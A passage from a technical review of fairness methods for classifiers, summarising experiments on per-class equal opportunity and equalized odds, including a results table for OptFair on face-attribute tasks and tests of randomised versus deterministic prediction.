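Xian and Zhao tested per-class equal opportunity directly, using five income brackets with five racial groups and the 28 occupations with two genders. Their classifiers did not take group membership as an input. LinearPost usually offered a better balance of accuracy and fairness than FairProjection, especially on these multi-class tasks. Adversarial training sometimes reached higher accuracy but could not make the gaps as small. For the occupations, they summarised the recall gaps by their root mean square, which can hide a large gap in one class. Beyond some point, tightening the tolerance reduced the gaps on the sample but not on new data. Adding group membership as an input generally made the original classifier more accurate but less fair, and in most cases the adjustment achieved smaller gaps.

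Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) report results for full equalized odds on photographs of faces. They built increasingly difficult tasks by combining attributes such as smiling and having a big nose into classes, and attributes such as being young and being male into groups. One version of their method, OptFair, changes the training, and the other adjusts a finished classifier. Neither requires a person's group at prediction time. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the largest difference in percentage points between any group's matrix entry and the same entry for the whole population.

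| Task | Ordinary training | OptFair, during training | OptFair, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 4 classes | 75.8 / 14.6 | 75.2 / 5.9 | 75.2 / 5.6 |
| 4 groups, 8 classes | 63.5 / 43.7 | 58.5 / 9.1 | 60.9 / 8.3 |
| 8 groups, 16 classes | 56.3 / 71.4 | 48.9 / 34.8 | 46.4 / 26.0 |

Recall is one of the entries compared, so each group's recall differs from the population's by at most these figures. With four classes, both versions came close to the target of 5 points and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. With 16 classes, adjusting the finished classifier lowered accuracy by 10 points and still left a difference of 26 points. That task has 128 combinations of group and class, so some of the remaining difference is probably sampling error.

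Zhang and colleagues also tested how much their results depend on randomness, using demographic parity on four datasets. When the adjusted classifier always chose the class with the highest probability instead of drawing one at random, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points and the parity gap grew by at most 0.3 points. The effect is small because class probabilities vary almost continuously from person to person, so moving a boundary slightly changes only a few labels. The same shortcut can undo the whole correction in Putzel and Lee's program, which uses only the original classifier's labels and so has to treat everyone with the same label and group alike.

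Applying one version of OptFair during training and the other afterwards rarely improved on using just one. In tests on exam scores and incomes, the combination generally gave results between those of the two versions used separately.
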